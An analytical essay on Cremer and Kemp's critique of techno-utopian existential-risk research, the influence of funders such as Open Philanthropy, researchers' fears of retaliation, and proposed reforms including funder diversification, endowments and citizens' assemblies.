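The best-known academic criticism of the field's relationship with its donors began as a paper that Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp posted online on 28 December 2021. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Open Philanthropy had given the Oxford institute over $14 million, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Cambridge centre, so Cremer and Kemp were criticising a way of thinking that their institutes' backers had helped to support.

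They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that it would be valuable to develop beings with much longer lives and greater abilities than present humans. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should create the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, no matter who enjoys it. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, we may be obliged to choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

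Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent end to technological progress. Cremer and Kemp point out that this would include a future in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years with roughly today's technology. Most people would probably consider that future far better than extinction, but the definition puts both in the same category.

Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that few people share the three beliefs. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association had 760 responses, and 90% of those who answered were men. Neither survey measures how many members of the public would agree with the beliefs if someone explained them.

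Cremer and Kemp call the approach undemocratic because it suits powerful people who are "contributing to existential risk". Wealthy technology entrepreneurs pay for much of the field and sometimes advise its institutes. By 1 December 2021, Open Philanthropy's database listed $196 million in grants related to AI risk, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other global catastrophic risks. Cremer and Kemp also think the field's ideas closely resemble a Silicon Valley ideology in which technological progress is inevitable and mostly good.

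The resemblance matters because it could affect which remedies researchers recommend. If nobody can stop a dangerous technology, it makes sense to build protective technology first. Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers rarely examine bans and moratoriums in as much detail as protective technology. They note that *The Precipice* identifies AI as the greatest risk of this century, yet recommends research on making advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping its development. An investor in AI could accept that advice without giving up anything.

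MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes a similar complaint from people in philosophy and philanthropy, that the movement avoids structural problems "in favor of abstract math". It reports that such complaints were growing as the movement became richer.

The evidence that donors' interests shaped the approach is weaker than the evidence that the approach suits them. Bostrom published his first definition of existential risk in 2002, thirteen years before Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority. Donors therefore can't have caused the idea, but they could have kept it dominant by funding people who agreed with it, which would be selection in the terms used earlier. Cremer and Kemp report that two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them by May 2021, while one of the few papers proposing an alternative framework had 24. The alternative dated only from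 2018, which explains part of the gap.

The field has also changed since they wrote. Tallinn now lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among his funding priorities, and some economists justify safety spending without counting future generations. A critic today would find it harder to claim that funders ignore restrictions, though grant lists still don't show how much money goes to supporting them.

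### What they want the field to do

Cremer and Kemp's first proposal is to separate the study of risk from arguments about what makes a future good. Scientists could then estimate the chance that a pandemic would kill everyone without first agreeing on whether humanity should settle other planets. When researchers rely on a moral view, Cremer and Kemp want them to state it openly.

They also want researchers to borrow methods from climate science and disaster planning. Existential risk researchers often start from a hazard, such as an engineered virus, and ask whether it could kill everyone. Disaster researchers also study who would be exposed, how vulnerable those people are, and whether the response might make things worse. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption could do enormous damage if it cut several important trade routes at once, but it would not appear on a list of hazards that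 could kill everyone directly.

Finally, they want a wider range of people to study the risks and judge the proposed remedies. They suggest sending policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would hear evidence and discuss it before deciding. They cite research suggesting that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of individually more able people who think alike. Citizens might also reject extreme proposals, such as constantly watching everyone to stop one person from building a terrible weapon.

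A citizens' assembly would do this only if its members got good information, and the people best able to explain AI risk are often the experts whose influence Cremer and Kemp want to reduce. Organisers could ask experts who disagree to brief the members together, but somebody would still have to choose those experts.

### Fears about funding before publication

Cremer wrote about how hard it had been to publish the paper. She and Kemp had asked more than 20 people to review it, about half of them because they expected those people to disagree. The published text was the 28th version. She said they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them and their institutes.

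According to Cremer, some reviewers tried to stop publication of the paper she wrote with Kemp, largely because they feared offending funders who shared the views it criticised. She said senior researchers told her and Kemp privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She added that she and Kemp didn't know whether these fears were justified.

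The account is evidence that researchers fear punishment, but it doesn't describe any funder threatening to withdraw a grant. But researchers may censor themselves even if every funder would have welcomed the criticism, and funders can't correct mistakes they never hear about. Some people thanked Cremer and Kemp in private and asked not to be named. One anonymous participant in the later discussion expected that open disagreement would ruin any chance of getting a job or a grant from effective altruist organisations.

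William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that he was sorry the critics had needed to worry about funding. He said he was keen to fund serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, and promised to consider suggestions within about a month. The offer was generous, but a critic who accepted it would depend on the approval of the person whose ideas they were criticising.

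### How other effective altruists replied

One of the most upvoted replies called the paper poorly argued, objecting that Cremer and Kemp had covered too many subjects and skipped the obvious answers to their criticisms. For example, they wrote that it was unclear why developing protective technologies first should be easier than banning dangerous ones. One possible answer is that a single laboratory can develop a vaccine without anyone else's permission, but a ban needs compliance from most of the countries that could develop the technology. The reply also asked how a democratic process would represent future generations, who can't vote.

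Cremer and Kemp answered that they had meant to list open questions, much like a research agenda, and that a criticism of a whole approach had to be broad. Their paper does include a partial answer about future generations, which is that living voters could die in a global catastrophe and so have selfish reasons to prevent one. Those reasons wouldn't lead voters to protect people born centuries from now against a danger that develops slowly.

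The same critic argued that funders must be free to reject weak work. If a funder had to keep paying anyone who criticised it, weak researchers could protect their income by becoming critics. Few people would disagree with the general point, since a funder with limited money has to turn down most proposals. The critic added that this paper didn't justify cutting anyone's funding.

It is much harder to say who should decide which work is weak. Other participants replied that people struggle to separate an argument's quality from their dislike of its conclusion. A funder who has spent ten years and $200 million on one approach may sincerely see an attack on it as careless. Grantmakers could reduce the problem by asking reviewers with opposing views to assess the same proposal and looking again at cases where their scores differ sharply, but this takes time they already lack.

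Several participants thought more funders would help more than new rules. If ten funders decided separately, a researcher rejected by all ten would have better reason to suspect that the work was poor, and a researcher who offended one could try the other nine. Cremer agreed that more sources of money were needed, but she also wanted to break up the largest funding bodies, give the community more control over grants, and protect whistleblowers.

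### Would more independent donors help?

Having several donors helps only if they judge projects independently. Suppose any one funder has a 50% chance of rejecting a sound but unpopular project. Three independent funders would all reject it 12.5% of the time. If two of them copy the third, it goes unfunded half the time, as it would with a single funder.

Legally separate funders can still be closely connected. *EA Funds organisational update* reports that Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund from February 2021, joined Open Philanthropy that April and held positions at both. The chair of its sister fund also held a position at Open Philanthropy from November 2022. Open Philanthropy also paid all of both funds' operating costs for a year. An applicant rejected by Open Philanthropy could still apply to the two funds, but might have met some of the same people.

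Having several independent funders also makes it more likely that someone will fund a harmful project. If three funders each have an independent 10% chance of mistakenly supporting such a project, the chance that at least one will do so is about 27%. This matters most for work that one group could use to cause lasting damage, such as research on dangerous pathogens. Funders could share warnings about such projects and still make their own decisions about everything else.

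*Funding Diversification is a Tradeoff* observes that the most sympathetic donor is usually the easiest to ask, so seeking others takes more of a charity's time. A charity that wants a balanced set of donors may also have to stay smaller. For example, one donor might be willing to support AIM, an organisation that helps start charities, at $8 million a year when others would stop at a lower amount. AIM would then have to choose between growing and keeping its funding balanced. The post still concludes that diversification is worth pursuing.

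If Coefficient supplies 54% of the field's money in 2026, grantees must get an average of 54% of their funding from it, weighted by budget. One charity can reduce its dependence by finding other donors, but unless those donors bring new money into the field, another charity will become more dependent.

*A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* suggests finding thousands of medium-sized donors. If 5,000 more people each gave $20,000 a year, they would provide $100 million. Charities could then worry less about what a few powerful people think. The sum is a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026, and these donors would support many other causes too. But $100 million could easily pay for the small amount of work that most needs independence, such as research that compares causes or examines the largest funders.

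Anthropic's many employees could provide much more money. But *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum post from before the company's share sale, compares the expected gifts with the sudden wealth of 2022, which changed the atmosphere of the community. A commenter on the post warned of more conflicts of interest and poorer judgement. Even if these donors disagree about many things, they may all be reluctant to fund campaigns against a company whose shares they own.

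### Separating research from fundraising

An organisation can make it harder for donors to influence its ranking of causes by keeping its researchers away from fundraising. Researchers could publish a ranking before showing it to donors, record the reasons for every later change, and report to managers who aren't responsible for raising money. Many newspapers use a similar separation to keep advertisers from influencing reporters.

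*Bad Omens in current EA Governance* describes what can happen without such a separation. Effective Ventures ran both Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, and several of the funds that Giving What We Can recommended. One of those funds granted $177,000 in July 2021 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, another Effective Ventures project. The movement's introductory website linked to 80,000 Hours, then also part of Effective Ventures, but not to its competitor Probably Good. Each of these recommendations may have been correct, but readers had no easy way to know, because the organisation giving the advice also benefited from it.

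Separate departments are cheap to create and would remove the most direct pressure. They don't help much if one donor pays for the whole organisation, since the researchers will know that their jobs depend on that donor. A ranking organisation could go further by limiting any donor to, say, a quarter of its research budget, though it might then have to manage with a much smaller staff.

### Endowments

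An endowment frees a research group from having to please donors every year. At a spending rate of 4%, a group that costs $5 million a year would need an endowment of $125 million. That is less than Coefficient's grant to Resolution, so a large donor could afford it. A donor who didn't want to fund the group permanently could pay $50 million upfront for ten years of work.

*Doing EA Better*, a long list of reforms posted by forum users, proposed applying this idea on a much larger scale, with donors putting a large part of their wealth into trusts run by effective altruist bodies. Whitaker objected that this would make support more expensive for donors and put some of them off. His objection is much weaker for a $50 million research endowment, because the donor would keep control of the rest of their wealth.

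The main drawback is that an endowed group can ignore good criticism as easily as bad. If its directors became attached to a mistaken ranking, donors couldn't force them to reconsider by withholding money. A donor may also choose the first directors, who then appoint people like themselves. A ten-year endowment reduces both problems, because the group would eventually have to convince someone that its work had been useful. But its researchers might grow more careful about offending donors as the ten years run out.

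### Who would vote?

In a list of reforms that Whitaker quotes, Cremer proposed that effective altruists make funding decisions collectively within five years, starting with small sums in a cause where mistakes would do little harm. *Doing EA Better* repeated the five-year aim and proposed splitting the biggest funders into smaller ones within three years.

Moskovitz replied that he had seriously considered Cremer's proposal. He disliked having the responsibility, even though he mostly deferred to Open Philanthropy's leaders, but he couldn't find a way to decide who would vote. Anyone can claim to be an effective altruist, he wrote, and control of billions of dollars would give people a strong reason to do so. A membership fee wouldn't keep out a determined group, and he recalled that outsiders had nearly taken over the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, in 2015.

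Choosing decision-makers at random makes it harder for a donor or campaign group to influence them beforehand. Moskovitz asked about this with Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, whose new organisation favours such lotteries. Rosenstein thought they could work for the residents of a particular place or for the whole world, but not for a loose movement with no agreed members.

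Moskovitz also worried that voters would choose popular causes over neglected ones. One of the top-rated funds on Giving What We Can's website was for climate change, which already receives far more money than AI safety. Cremer and Kemp might answer that he was assuming the voters were wrong. If a fair process gave more to climate change, that could be a reason to question the existing ranking.

Alexander Berger found the moral argument for community control hard to understand. If people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, then people in places like Kenya should decide on malaria funding, and everyone should have a say in decisions about extinction. Effective altruists are a small, self-selected group, so giving them the vote would only replace a very small elite with a slightly larger one. Berger found the practical case for spreading decisions among more people stronger, for example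 through regranting.

His objection doesn't apply to the assemblies in *Democratising Risk*, which would draw on the general public and judge policies instead of grants. A government could ask a randomly chosen assembly whether companies should need permission to train the most powerful AI systems. The members would have a clear claim to decide because they would live with the result, but they would be poorly placed to choose between two research proposals on deception in AI models.

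A small experiment could show whether panels make useful funding decisions. Coefficient could set aside $10 million, 1% of its expected AI commitments for 2026, for grants its staff consider just above or just below the standard for approval. The staff would give up little, since they are nearly indifferent about those projects. After a few years, outside reviewers who didn't know who had chosen each project could compare the results. The panel might also find good projects that the staff overlooked, which would be useful even if its average choice were worse than the staff's.

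Moskovitz suggested a more limited reform, an appeals board for complaints about conflicts of interest or retaliation. Open Philanthropy would keep the final decision but would have strong reasons to follow the board's advice. Such a board would have given the researchers who feared for their funding in 2021 somewhere to complain, but it couldn't have helped those who said nothing.
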